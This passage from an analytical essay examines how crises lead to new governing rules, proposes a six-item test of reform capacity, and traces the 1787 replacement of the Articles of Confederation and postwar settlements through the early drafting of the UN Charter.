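Capoccia describes three situations in which earlier conditions are a poor guide to the outcome. Conditions may favour a change that no leader organises people to support. A change may narrowly fail. Or the outcome may be one that no participant wanted. He illustrates the third with Stathis Kalyvas's study of Catholic political parties in Western Europe. Both the Church and conservative politicians opposed the creation of such parties, but the moves each made against anticlerical liberals in the late nineteenth century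 produced them anyway. In France the conditions looked right, but no such party emerged.

Capoccia uses the British Reform Act of 1832 as an example of how favourable conditions can go unused for decades. Ertman credits the Act largely to the decisions of Peel and Wellington, but he places both men within two long-running conflicts, one over the rights of religious minorities and the other over "Old Corruption", the critics' name for a system of patronage and paid offices with few duties.

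The sequence of events makes his emphasis on their choices plausible. In 1829 Wellington, the prime minister, and Peel, the government's leader in the House of Commons, carried the Catholic emancipation they had long opposed, and split their own party. In November 1830 Wellington declared that the system of representation needed no reform, and his government fell that month. Earl Grey's new ministry introduced a reform bill, which the House of Lords rejected in October 1831. The Lords gave way in June 1832, after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the bill's opponents and Wellington stopped resisting.

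Ertman disputes the view that mounting pressure forced the change, pointing to earlier surges of demand that brought no reform. If those surges were as strong as the one around 1830, pressure alone cannot explain why reform came when it did. But their strength is hard to measure, and the early 1830s saw serious riots. The case is good evidence that public demand was not sufficient, though it does not show that Peel, Wellington and Grey would have changed anything without it.

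Some methodologists would rule out this kind of argument because they hold that an event in a single case either happened or did not, so its real probability was 1 or 0. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, calls this the "inevitability framework" and points out that people often reason otherwise. For example, military commanders reviewing a successful mission still want to know how likely it was to fail. Dunning is right that researchers who exclude chance in advance can never find it, but defining every juncture as involving free choice risks assuming chance where there was none.

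For judging whether a future crisis could lead to new rules, the two sides are closer than they look. People choose whether to write a draft or build a coalition, but once a crisis arrives, the existing drafts and coalitions are prior conditions that nobody can change quickly.

### A test of capacity

Soifer's productive conditions include anything that shapes the outcome, from ideas to luck. Capacity is narrower. It consists of the people, drafts, forum, authority and procedure needed to turn a crisis into agreed rules. The works above, together with the research on veto players, suggest six things to look for:

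1. a convenor with standing;
2. a worked-out draft;
3. delegates with authority;
4. a decision rule that one holdout cannot block;
5. a route to ratification;
6. means of enforcement.

This list is a synthesis that none of the scholars discussed here proposes, and nobody has tested it against a large set of cases. Its main advantage is that an observer can check each item before knowing how the crisis ends. The items are not fully independent, since one dominant state might call the meeting, supply the text and enforce the result. They also don't guarantee a good settlement, or one that any of the parties would have chosen.

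A convenor has standing if the parties will accept its invitation, and even a powerful state may lack it. If Corran, which wants more money for the league than the other members do, calls a conference on revenue, Arden may suspect its purpose and stay away, or call a rival conference. The economist William Ferguson analyses radical reform as a set of collective-action problems, in which people who would all gain from acting together may each wait for someone else to begin. Within a state, an office can settle who begins. Hogan stresses that a politician who champions new ideas must hold a position from which to challenge existing arrangements, as de la Madrid did once he was president. Independent states often have no such office, and without an accepted convenor the crisis may end before they agree where to meet.

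Having a draft ready matters because the opportunity for change may close before anyone can write one. A draft also gives people a specific alternative to unite behind. Without one, judging by Legro's argument, they will return to the old arrangement. If a league needs more money, for example, a draft for constitution-scale change has to specify who sets the tax, by what vote, what happens to a member that refuses to pay, and how the members can later amend the arrangement. Virginia's delegates took a plan to Philadelphia in 1787, and American officials worked on a United Nations charter well before the conference of 1945. A draft is not sufficient, however. Poincaré had most of his programme for the French public finances two years before he could carry it out.

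Delegates must have the authority to make concessions. Suppose a text has ten disputed clauses and the delegates must send each one home for instructions, one after another. If every reply takes two weeks, a single round of compromises takes twenty weeks, and the replies may contradict each other. Delegates without authority can also make promises that their governments then disown, which makes the other side less willing to concede anything next time. Delegates do not need the authority to give final approval, but they need enough to trade one clause for another.

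A unanimity rule can block a reform that nearly everyone supports. If each of a league's twelve members independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all twelve accept is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, while the chance that at least nine accept is above 99 per cent. Unanimity may do worse in practice, because a member that knows its vote is indispensable can refuse in order to get a better deal. This item overlaps with Soifer's permissive conditions, since a veto is itself a constraint that a crisis may or may not loosen. In 1832 the threat to create new peers removed the Lords' veto without changing the formal rule. Reformers in an international body can sometimes let the willing members go ahead alone, but that fails if the member left outside is the one whose cooperation the new rules most need.

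Ratification is the approval that a drafted settlement needs before it binds, and it usually comes after the most urgent phase of the crisis. Suppose that, with revenue at 10 million, the three states of the original league sign a treaty that would raise it to 60 million. Arden wants 40 million, so it prefers 60 to 10 because 60 is closer. By the time its parliament votes eighteen months later, trade has recovered and the old treaty brings in 50 million again. That is closer still to what Arden wants, so its parliament rejects the new treaty. A fast procedure reduces this danger. So does having the draft ratified by bodies that would not lose power under it, although those that would lose power may then dispute whether the approval was lawful. If the procedure has not been agreed in advance, opponents who have lost on substance can contest the procedure as well.

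Enforcement determines whether an approved settlement changes what people do. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia reviews, explain that when people expect a rule to be stable and enforced, they invest in skills and organisations suited to it, which makes the rule harder to replace. When governments repeatedly overturn or ignore rules, people do not make those investments, so the next group that wants to discard the rules can do so more easily. In the league, if Bray and Corran doubt that anyone will make Arden pay, they have little reason to disband their own tax offices or plan around the common budget. They might even withhold their own payments, and the league would soon be short of money again, although all three had ratified the treaty.

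## How did the 1787 convention replace the Articles of Confederation?

The Articles of Confederation, in force from March 1781, were the first written constitution of the United States. They gave control of war, diplomacy and the common debt to a Congress in which each of the thirteen states had one vote. They allowed amendments only if Congress and all thirteen state legislatures agreed. In 1787 a convention proposed a different government and an easier rule for approving it, and eleven states had accepted both by the end of July 1788.

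### Congress could ask for money but could not tax

Congress paid for the first years of the war against Britain by printing money, but by 1780 the money had lost so much value that Congress stopped printing it. It then relied on requisitions, which were requests to the states for money. Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation* explains that Congress divided the sum it needed among the states according to the value of their improved land, and each legislature then taxed its own citizens to pay its share. Congress had no means of compelling a legislature to pay.

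A state legislature often had good reason not to pay. Suppose that each dollar in the common treasury brought benefits worth three dollars, spread evenly over the thirteen states. The state that paid the dollar would get back 3/13 of a dollar, or about 23 cents. All the states would gain if everyone paid, but each would gain more if only the others did. Edmund Randolph of Virginia complained that every state used "the probable delinquency of other States" as its pretext for not paying (quoted in Dougherty 2009, *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*).

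In October 1781 Congress asked the states for $8 million for the coming year, and by the end of 1783 it had received about $1.5 million. Over the decade the states paid well under half of what Congress requested. In *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), Dougherty asks why the states paid as much as they did, rather than why they fell short, since a purely self-interested state should have paid almost nothing. States paid partly because money sent to Congress sometimes came back as troops on their own frontiers, or as interest to their own citizens who held federal debt. In those cases, the return on a dollar was more than 23 cents.

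That incentive was weak in states without a large port because they could not raise much from import duties and had to tax farmers instead. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*, and town meetings in New Hampshire refused to pay because they did not have the means.

### How single states blocked the import duty

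Congress had looked for a remedy even before the Articles took effect. On 3 February 1781 it asked the states for power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay the war debts. *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution at the University of Wisconsin, explains that when the Articles came into force less than a month later, the request became an amendment that needed the approval of all thirteen states. By the autumn of 1782 every state except Rhode Island had agreed. Rhode Island still refused, and in December Virginia withdrew its consent.

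Congress tried again in April 1783, with concessions. According to the Center's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), the duty would expire after twenty-five years, the money could go only towards the war debts, and the states would appoint the collectors. Congress also asked the states to raise a combined 1.5 million dollars a year, with shares ranging from 16,030 dollars for Georgia to 256,487 for Virginia. None of this would take effect until every state had accepted all of it.

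By April 1786 only New York had not approved the duty, as John Jay, the secretary for foreign affairs, reported in *To John Adams from John Jay, 7 April 1786*. New York then approved it, but on terms that would have left state officers in control of collection and let merchants pay in the state's paper money. Congress asked New York twice in August to reconsider. The Center's *N.Y. Chronology* (2023) records the Assembly's refusal on 15 February 1787, six days before Congress called the convention.

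New York was in a similar position to Arden in the invented league. Its port taxed goods on their way to New Jersey and Connecticut, so the state profited from the arrangement that left Congress short of money, and it had little reason to change its mind when Congress's finances got worse. Calvin Johnson, a law professor, argues in *Impost Begat Convention* that the Articles would plausibly have survived if New York had accepted the duty. The title comes from Alexander Hamilton, and an impost is an import duty.

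Congress made one more attempt to work within the rules. In August 1786 a committee reported seven amendments, which the Center's *Amendments to the Articles of Confederation Proposed by a Grand Committee* (2024) prints in full. Congress could regulate trade if nine states agreed. A state that paid Congress late would owe an extra 10 per cent a year, and if it still had not acted after ten months when most other states had, Congress could collect the tax there itself. New taxes lasting up to fifteen years would need the approval of eleven state legislatures instead of thirteen, although all thirteen would first have to approve that change. The proposals never reached the states, because the northern and southern states were quarrelling over a treaty that Jay wanted to negotiate with Spain. There is no record that Congress discussed them.

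### From a dispute over rivers to a convention

The idea of a convention was at least six years old by 1787. Hamilton had proposed one in September 1780, and the New York legislature asked Congress for one in 1782. Congress passed the request from committee to committee and dropped it in September 1783.

In March 1785 commissioners from Virginia and Maryland met at Alexandria, and then at Mount Vernon, George Washington's house nearby, to settle their dealings on the Potomac and Chesapeake Bay. In January 1786 Virginia invited all the states to discuss trade at Annapolis that September. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Annapolis Convention of 1786* traces this meeting back to the 1785 talks. Some New Englanders suspected a political purpose. Stephen Higginson, a Boston merchant, observed that few of the men chosen had ever been in commerce. James Madison, one of Virginia's delegates,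 had little hope for the meeting. "I almost despair of success", he wrote to Thomas Jefferson in a letter that Durante quotes in *The Annapolis Convention, 1786*.

Twelve men from five states turned up. Four other states had appointed commissioners who did not arrive in time, and four, including Maryland, the host, had appointed none. The twelve decided they were too few to discuss trade, approved a report that Hamilton had drafted, and adjourned after three days. New Jersey had told its commissioners to consider "other important matters" besides trade, and the report recommended a new convention with that wider brief, to meet in Philadelphia on the second Monday of May 1787. The report, as printed in the Center's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024), still assumes that Congress would have to agree to any changes and every legislature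 to confirm them.

Delegates from Massachusetts led the opposition in Congress. One of them, Rufus King, told his state's legislature in October that only Congress could propose amendments. Congress did nothing more that autumn and then had no quorum until 12 February 1787. By then, seven states had chosen delegates to the Philadelphia convention without waiting for Congress.

Massachusetts, meanwhile, faced an armed rising. From late August 1786, farmers in the west of the state forced courts to close to stop them from hearing suits for debts and unpaid taxes. Daniel Shays, a former army captain, became the farmers' best-known leader. Congress could not raise a force to help, and wealthy men in Boston lent the money for a state army, which scattered the rebels in early February 1787. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) calculated that the states had enough resources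 to pay for a national army, and attributed the failure to the conflict between the states' common interest and each state's incentive to withhold its share.

Farmers in New Hampshire had surrounded the legislature in September, some shouting for the abolition of debts, and a party that favoured paper money had taken power in Rhode Island. Newspapers and letters spread a story that the state's legislature was considering a bill to divide all property equally every thirteen years. The Center's *Introduction to the Actions of Congress in Calling for a Convention* (2024) attributes the change of mood in Congress to these events.

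Congress was still divided over calling a convention in February 1787. On 19 February a committee of Congress endorsed the Annapolis report by a single vote. Two days later New York's delegates moved that Congress call its own convention, at an unspecified time and place. The Center's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024) gives the roll call: three states for, four against, two evenly divided, and two whose votes did not count because each had only one delegate present. Massachusetts then proposed a convention in Philadelphia on the date already set, "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". This motion passed eight states to one, with Connecticut against.

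Who called the convention is still disputed. *Who Called the Constitutional Convention?* (2016), published by the Independence Institute, an advocacy group, credits Virginia. The resolution in Congress still helped, because men who wanted a stronger government doubted whether they could legally meet without it. Jay questioned whether legislatures had any authority to alter constitutions. Washington favoured the convention but thought that it might not be legal "in strict propriety" and that a recommendation from Congress would make it look more legitimate. After the resolution, six more states chose delegates or confirmed an earlier choice, and only Rhode Island refused.

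### The summer in Philadelphia

The states chose 74 men as delegates. The Center's *Introduction to the Actions of the States in Calling for a Convention* (2024) counts fourteen who declined and five who never came. Patrick Henry, who later led the opposition in Virginia, was among those who declined. Of the 55 who attended, thirteen left before 5 September. The convention was due to open on 14 May, but delegates from seven states were not present until the 25th. It then elected Washington as its president. He had hesitated for months about attending, and his presence reassured people who might otherwise have distrusted the convention.

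Madison had spent much of the previous year preparing. He studied earlier confederacies, ancient and modern, partly in books that Jefferson had sent him from Paris. In April he wrote a memorandum on the "vices" of the American system, and he sent Washington an outline of a new one. While Virginia's delegates waited for the others to arrive, they met daily and turned these ideas into fifteen resolutions, the Virginia Plan, which Randolph presented on 29 May.

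The plan would have replaced Congress with a legislature of two houses, with larger or richer states having more votes in both. This legislature would choose the executive and could veto state laws. The plan also called for national courts, and for conventions elected by the people to approve the result. On 30 May, less than a week after they began work, the delegates voted by six states to one, with New York divided, for a national government with a supreme legislature, executive and judiciary. Balkinization's *The Original Meaning of Federalism* (2023) stresses that the delegates clearly distinguished such a government from a compact among sovereign states, and chose the government by a lopsided margin.

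The delegates also agreed to keep their debates secret. They voted by state, as Congress did, but a majority of the states present could decide a question and later reopen it. The official journal did not record how individuals voted, so a delegate could change his mind without his constituents finding out. Because of the secrecy, the public did not learn that the convention was abandoning the Articles until there was a finished text to compare with them. Jefferson admired the delegates but called the secrecy "so abominable a precedent".

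On 15 June William Paterson introduced the New Jersey Plan. It kept the single Congress with equal votes, but let it tax imports, regulate trade and use force against states that did not pay. The plan would have looked bold a year earlier, but by mid-June it was the cautious alternative to one that the delegates had spent two weeks amending. They set it aside on 19 June by seven states to three, with Maryland divided.

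The states' votes on 19 June between the Virginia and New Jersey Plans did not closely follow the instructions they had given their delegates. Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* asks whether delegates with broad instructions, based on the Annapolis report, tended to support the Virginia Plan, while those sent under Congress's narrower resolution preferred the New Jersey Plan. But New Jersey and Delaware had given their delegates the broad instructions and voted for the New Jersey Plan, while Massachusetts, Connecticut and South Carolina had used Congress's resolution and voted to continue with the Virginia Plan. New Jersey and Delaware both had small populations, so they would lose influence if votes were allocated by population.

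Virginia had more than twelve times as many people as Delaware, whose legislature had forbidden its delegates to give up the states' equal vote. On 2 July the convention split evenly, five states to five with Georgia divided, on whether each state should have one vote in the upper house. It then gave the question to a committee with one member from each state. The committee did not include Madison or James Wilson of Pennsylvania, two of the firmest opponents of equal votes. In a dissertation on legislative procedure, Carlsen (2012) finds that five of the convention's twelve committees did not reflect the views of the whole body, though this committee may or may not have been one of them.

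The committee proposed representation by population in the lower house, which alone could originate money bills, and an equal vote for each state in the upper house. On 16 July the convention accepted the proposal by five states to four. Massachusetts's delegates were evenly split, New York did not vote because two of its three delegates had gone home in protest, and New Hampshire's delegates had not yet arrived. Delegates from the larger states met the next morning to consider going ahead on their own terms, but could not agree to do so.

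### The bargains over slavery

Representation by population raised the question of whom to count. The southern states wanted to count enslaved people, who could not vote, and the convention settled on three fifths of them. The ratio came from the 1783 proposal to share expenses among the states by population. At the census of 1790 Virginia had about 455,000 free inhabitants and 293,000 enslaved. Its population for purposes of representation was therefore

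455,000 + (3/5 × 293,000) = about 631,000,

or 39 per cent more than its free population. The same count affected the choice of president, since each state's electors equalled its members in both houses.

In late August the delegates traded concessions on two other matters. Georgia and South Carolina wanted to keep importing enslaved people, and New England wanted Congress to regulate shipping by a simple majority instead of two thirds. The final text barred Congress from prohibiting the slave trade before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until then. New England got its simple majority. The delegates also added a clause requiring the return of people who escaped from slavery to another state.

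*Voting on Slavery at the Constitutional Convention* (2008), the first statistical study of these votes, found that delegates did not simply follow their states' interests. On apportionment, a delegate's own interests and religious background strengthened the effect of his state's interests. The bargain kept the southern delegations in the convention. Nearly 700,000 enslaved people, about 18 per cent of the population, had no part in it. Neither did women or the Native American nations whose land the states were claiming, and none of the farmers who had followed Shays were delegates.

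### Changing the rule for changing the rules

On 17 September the delegates signed the Constitution. Rakove's *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* (1999) counts 42 delegates still present, of whom Randolph, George Mason and Elbridge Gerry refused to sign. The closing formula could still accurately declare "the Unanimous Consent of the States present" (*In Defense of the Constitution's Attestation Clause*), because it counted state delegations rather than individuals.

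Article VII of the Constitution provided that ratification by conventions in nine states would establish it "between the States so ratifying the Same". The Articles of Confederation had required Congress and all thirteen state legislatures to approve any change. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ratification Clause* says that the delegates devised the new procedure because they thought success under the old one improbable. Rhode Island had refused even to attend the convention, so unanimous approval was very unlikely.

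The new rule also changed what a state would get by refusing. Suppose a state values the old Confederation at 5, the new Constitution at 3 and being on its own at 1. Under the unanimity rule it votes no, because its refusal preserves the Confederation. Once nine other states have joined the new union, however, the Confederation is gone, so the same state compares 3 with 1 and votes yes. Reformers had failed for nearly four years to persuade New York to accept the import duty of 1783 on Congress's terms. Now they could remove the option the state preferred without having to change its view.

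Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal, in a 1995 article on the "unconventional founding", call the replacement of the Articles "flagrantly illegal". Ackerman argues that the reformers made up for the illegality by winning consent at each of five stages, which he calls signalling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. State legislatures sent delegates, Congress passed the text on to the states, the states held elections, and each step made the next harder to refuse.

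Akhil Amar, another constitutional lawyer, replies that the states had broken the Articles so often that nobody was still bound by them. Madison made a similar argument, but Ackerman and Katyal answer that he failed to persuade his fellow delegates, and Rakove agrees. The Tenth Amendment Center's *Why the Framers Thought Ratification by Only Nine States Was Sufficient* (2022), from an advocacy group, points out that Congress raised no objection and that all thirteen states had ratified within three years. But the new government began work in the spring of 1789 with eleven states, and the later consent of North Carolina and Rhode Island cannot show that the others were entitled to proceed without them.

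Rakove gives the most interesting defence of the convention. He doubts that "illegal" is the right word, since no court could have tried the act and the delegates could only make proposals. He also argues that the decision to ratify through state conventions was principled as well as convenient. Legislatures had approved the Articles much as they would pass a statute, and lawyers held that when two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. A legislature that broke the Articles could therefore claim to be within its rights. Massachusetts had found a better method for its constitution of 1780, which an elected convention drafted and the towns approved. A constitution ratified by the people would take precedence over any later act of a legislature.

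This argument is persuasive about the use of conventions, but it doesn't justify lowering the number of states required from thirteen to nine. Approval by conventions in all thirteen states would have given the Constitution just as much authority. Rakove concedes that the framers had expedient reasons for breaking the unanimity rule, and their supporters were largely open about it. In Pennsylvania, Hugh Henry Brackenridge said that the Confederation was already under "sentence of death". On the number of states, at least, Ackerman and Katyal are right that the framers knowingly broke the existing rule.

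### Eighteen votes

Congress sent the text to the states on 28 September 1787 without recommending it. Its supporters, who called themselves Federalists, moved fast in the states where they were strong. When opponents in Pennsylvania stayed away from the assembly to prevent a quorum, a crowd in Philadelphia dragged two of them back to their seats. By 9 January 1788 five states had ratified, three of them unanimously. The opponents, known as Anti-Federalists, were not yet well organised, and the larger contests were still to come.

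| Convention | Date | For | Against | Switches that would have reversed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187 | 168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57 | 47 | 6 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89 | 79 | 6 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34 | 32 | 2 |

If eighteen of the 580 delegates in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York had switched their votes, all three states would have rejected the Constitution. New Hampshire was the ninth state to ratify, which, as the National Constitution Center notes, put the Constitution into effect. But without Virginia and New York, the union would have lacked its most populous state and one of its chief ports, and its territory would have been divided.

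The Federalists won ratification in Massachusetts, where they had probably begun in a minority, by promising amendments. John Hancock, the governor, proposed that the convention ratify without conditions and recommend changes at the same time. Every later convention except Maryland's also recommended amendments. The Anti-Federalists faced a commitment problem, because they had to consent first and trust the new Congress to act afterwards. Madison, who had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, introduced one in June 1789, and ten amendments were in force by December 1791. They took little power from Congress and left out the limits on its power to tax that several conventions had requested.

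Anti-Federalists won 46 of the 65 seats in New York's ratifying convention but still lost the vote. During the debates, delegates learned that New Hampshire and then Virginia had ratified, and Federalists warned that New York City might secede from the state to join the Union. The most prominent delegate to change sides was Melancton Smith, who had represented New York in the old Congress. Johnson says Smith and his allies switched to keep New York in the Union. They liked the Constitution no better than before, so their votes are a clear example of the pressure Article VII put on states that had not ratified.

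North Carolina did not ratify until November 1789. Rhode Island's town meetings rejected the Constitution by roughly ten to one in March 1788, with most Federalists boycotting the vote, and the state did not call a convention until January 1790. In May the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island and demand payment of its share of the debt, while Providence, its main commercial town, threatened to secede. The convention then ratified by two votes. Every state had formally consented to join, but Rhode Island did so under the threat of an embargo.

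### Was there a crisis, and whose was it?

John Fiske's *The Critical Period of American History* (1888) describes the 1780s as a slide towards anarchy that the convention stopped. Merrill Jensen, in *The New Nation* (1950), thought that the men who wanted a stronger government had exaggerated the decade's troubles. He described a country recovering from war, with trade reviving and states paying off their debts. Hamilton was already asking for a convention in 1780, six years before Shays' Rebellion, which supports Jensen's suspicion that the push for a stronger government began before the emergency.

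Jensen's argument does not easily explain why Massachusetts changed its position, however. Its delegates blocked the convention in October 1786, then moved the resolution that called it in February 1787. The main event in between was an armed rising in their own state, which Congress could not help to put down. Since the rising was over by the time they voted, they were probably moved more by fear of another one than by any present danger. The story about Rhode Island dividing up everyone's property, true or not, would have frightened them in the same way. A crisis can loosen old rules if the people who hold the vetoes believe it is real, and Jensen's evidence about trade and debt does not rule out that they did.

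Charles Beard, in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913), asked which groups just before 1787 could expect immediate benefits from the Constitution, given the kind of property they held. He concluded that men with money in trade, manufacturing and above all government debt had written the Constitution and secured its ratification over the opposition of farmers and debtors. Historians in the 1950s criticized this argument heavily. Forrest McDonald, for example, examined the delegates' holdings and found that the delegates did not divide along the lines Beard described.

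Later statistical work revived part of Beard's economic interpretation. *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt 1984) compared individual delegates' votes with their economic and personal characteristics and found significant patterns, with a division of interests broadly like the one Beard had described. McGuire's later book also covers the ratifying conventions. In a review for the Independent Institute, Russell Sobel reports that delegates' votes correlated with their debt holdings, their slave ownership and the commercial development of their home areas. These interests affected votes at the margin and shaped particular clauses more than the overall design.

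The data on delegates' votes are limited. The convention recorded votes by state, so researchers have to infer how each man voted from notes and letters, and for twenty years they all used the same sixteen roll calls. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007) reconstructed those votes from the primary sources in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, excluded delegates who had been absent, and still found that personal interests mattered. *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2013) covers more than 600 roll calls. Even if they all hold up, the correlations show only which delegates wanted which clauses once the convention was sitting. They don't explain why reform succeeded in 1787, since creditors had also wanted Congress to have a revenue in 1783 and did not get it.

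Max Edling, in *A Revolution in Favor of Government* (2003), emphasizes war. European states paid for wars by borrowing, which they could do because they could tax. Congress could not reliably tax or borrow, while British troops still held forts on American soil and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. Johnson likewise thinks the Constitution's first purpose was to give Congress a tax of its own, so that it could pay its debts and borrow again in the next war. This explains well why so many people agreed that something had to change. It explains less well how much changed, because the delegates rejected the New Jersey Plan, which would have given Congress an import duty.

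Michael Klarman's *The Framers' Coup* (2016) fills some of that gap. During the slump of the mid-1780s, several state legislatures had printed money or given relief to debtors, and Klarman reads the Constitution as a reaction by an elite that thought the states had become too democratic. The Constitution forbids states to issue paper money or impair contracts. It also gives senators six-year terms and originally had state legislatures elect them. Gerry told the convention that the country's troubles came from "the excess of democracy". Hogeland (2011), in *Constitutional Convention Delegates Had Common Goal*, also treats the struggle between elites and ordinary Americans over finance as central, though he grants that Beard made mistakes.

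The framers then submitted their work to elected conventions and came close to losing, which is a problem for Klarman's argument. In New York, an unusually large share of men could vote for the delegates. Klarman replies that voters could choose only between the framers' text and nothing, which fairly describes the effect of Article VII. The evidence suggests that weak finances made reform necessary, that the unrest of 1786 won over people who had been blocking it, and that the delegates' dislike of the state legislatures led them to go well beyond the repair Congress had asked for.

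### Where it could have failed

Some of the narrow escapes mattered more than others. If the committee in Congress had voted against the convention on 19 February, delegates from at least six states would probably have met in Philadelphia anyway, with less authority. The vote on 2 July was more dangerous. If Georgia had voted with the large states instead of dividing, the proposal to give states equal votes in the Senate would have lost by six to five, and Delaware's delegates had instructions not to accept that. In February 1788 Federalists in New Hampshire lacked a majority and got the state's ratifying convention adjourned until June. A rejection there, two weeks after the close vote in Massachusetts, might have stiffened the opposition in Virginia and New York.

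The amendments Congress drafted in August 1786 are a useful comparison for the six-item test of capacity, because the same states faced nearly the same problems as in 1787 but left the Articles unchanged.

| Item | Congress's amendments, 1786 | Philadelphia, 1787–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Congress, with an undisputed right to propose | Virginia and the Annapolis delegates, then Congress |
| Draft | Seven amendments | The Virginia Plan |
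| Delegates' authority | Members whom their states could recall at any time | Broad in some states, narrow in others, and widely exceeded |
| Decision rule | Thirteen legislatures | A majority of the states present, then nine conventions |
| Ratification | By bodies that would lose power | By conventions elected for the purpose |
| Enforcement | Congress collects from states that default | Congress taxes people directly and has its own courts |

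In 1786, Congress had a detailed draft and a better legal claim to propose it than anyone at Annapolis. But it had no way to adopt the changes if one state refused, and no way to have them ratified by a body that wouldn't lose power under them. Shays' Rebellion came between this attempt and the Philadelphia convention, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of these two obstacles. The test also took some of its examples from Philadelphia, so a good fit here is weak evidence that the list is right.

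Philadelphia meets the criterion of delegate authority less clearly than the others. Most delegates had instructions to revise the Articles and report to Congress and the states. They were able to exceed those instructions because they could bind nobody until the state ratifying conventions had voted. Federal enforcement existed only on paper until 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked collectors of a federal whiskey tax. Washington, by then president, called out about 13,000 militia from four states, and the resistance collapsed before they arrived.

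## When have wars led states to rewrite the international order?

Unlike the American states under the Articles of Confederation, independent countries usually have nothing like a shared Congress, and the largest changes to the rules between them have mostly followed great wars. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) identifies 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. War destroys the old rules and leaves some states much stronger than others, so the winners have to decide how to use their new power.

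### Why a victor might accept limits

According to Ikenberry, a victor has three options. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute as it comes up. It can abandon the other states and go home. Or it can create institutions that restrict every state, including itself, in the hope that weaker states will accept them willingly. The third option immediately limits the victor's freedom. But its lead will probably shrink, and rules it writes while strong may keep favouring it afterwards. The weaker states get some assurance that the victor will neither bully nor desert them.

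In an invented example, dealings between a victor and its neighbours are worth 100 units in each of four decades. If they settle every dispute by pressure, they waste 20 of the 100. The victor takes 80 per cent of the remainder in the first decade, then 60, 40 and 20 per cent as its lead disappears. Its total is 64 + 48 + 32 + 16 = 160, and the neighbours also get 160. If they instead agree on rules that waste nothing and give the victor 55 units a decade, the victor gets 220 over the four decades and the neighbours get 180.

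Both sides gain from the agreement, but it is fragile. In the first decade the victor could take 64 by pressure instead of 55, and in the last the neighbours could take 64 instead of 45. Each side needs a reason to believe that the other will keep to the agreement.

Ikenberry thinks such a bargain is more likely when the victor has a large lead over the other states and when the states are democracies. A victor with a large lead can give up more in the short term, and the others have more to fear from a world without rules. Outsiders can watch a democratic government at work and lobby it, and he argues that democracies find it harder to leave institutions once they have joined.

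| Settlement | Leading state | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain | A strong lead, but few of the parties were democratic | Some consultation between great powers, but a proposed general security guarantee failed |
| 1919 | United States | A smaller lead than in 1945, mostly democracies among the Western victors | A bargain within reach, but the United States stayed out |
| 1945 | United States | A very large lead, with democracies in the West | A dense network of institutions among the industrial democracies |

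Three cases cannot show which condition matters more, especially since both were most favourable in 1945. The failure of 1919 is a problem for the theory. Ikenberry blames Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and conflicts among the Allies, and calls these causes more "idiosyncratic" than structural. If he is right, a large lead and democratic partners make a settlement possible but do not produce one, which puts them closer to Soifer's permissive conditions than to his productive ones.

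### How the League of Nations failed in the Senate

In 1917 Wilson had set up the Inquiry, a secret group of about 150 experts, to plan for the peace, but he lacked Republican support. He needed it because the Covenant, the League's founding text, was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which required the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In the elections of November 1918 Wilson had asked for a Democratic Congress, but voters gave the Republicans both chambers. He then went to Paris with no senators in his delegation.

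Many Republicans objected to Article 10 of the League Covenant, which committed members to defend one another's territory against attack, because they feared it could draw the country into wars that Congress had not chosen. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed ratifying the treaty with a list of reservations, and Wilson told Democrats to vote against that version. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with and without the reservations. On 19 March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favour of the version with reservations, seven votes short of the 56 needed to ratify the treaty and join the League. Many of the votes against came from Wilson's own supporters.

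*Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, offers a different explanation, that Congress rejected the League because it gave the United States no veto. The note was published by Forethought, a research organisation interested in how governments might reach an agreement on advanced AI. It is based on 20 hours of work, mostly with two histories of the UN's founding, and no specialist has reviewed it. The League's Covenant is evidence against this explanation. Article 5 required unanimity for most decisions of the League's Council, where the United States would have had a permanent seat. The United States could not have vetoed the Council's report on a dispute to which it was a party, but the senators' main complaint was about obligations.

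### Who drafted the UN Charter, and when

Planning for the next settlement began within two weeks of the German invasion of Poland. The Council on Foreign Relations says two of its officers went to the State Department on 12 September 1939 to offer help. That month Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, put his assistant Leo Pasvolsky in charge of postwar planning.

The work soon stalled and resumed in earnest only in early 1942, after the United States had entered the war. A subcommittee on international organisation then met 45 times in nine months and sent President Franklin Roosevelt a draft in March 1943. By 29 December 1943 the draft had most of what became the Charter: a small council for security matters in which the great powers held a veto, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had declared in Moscow only two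 months earlier that they wanted a general international organisation.

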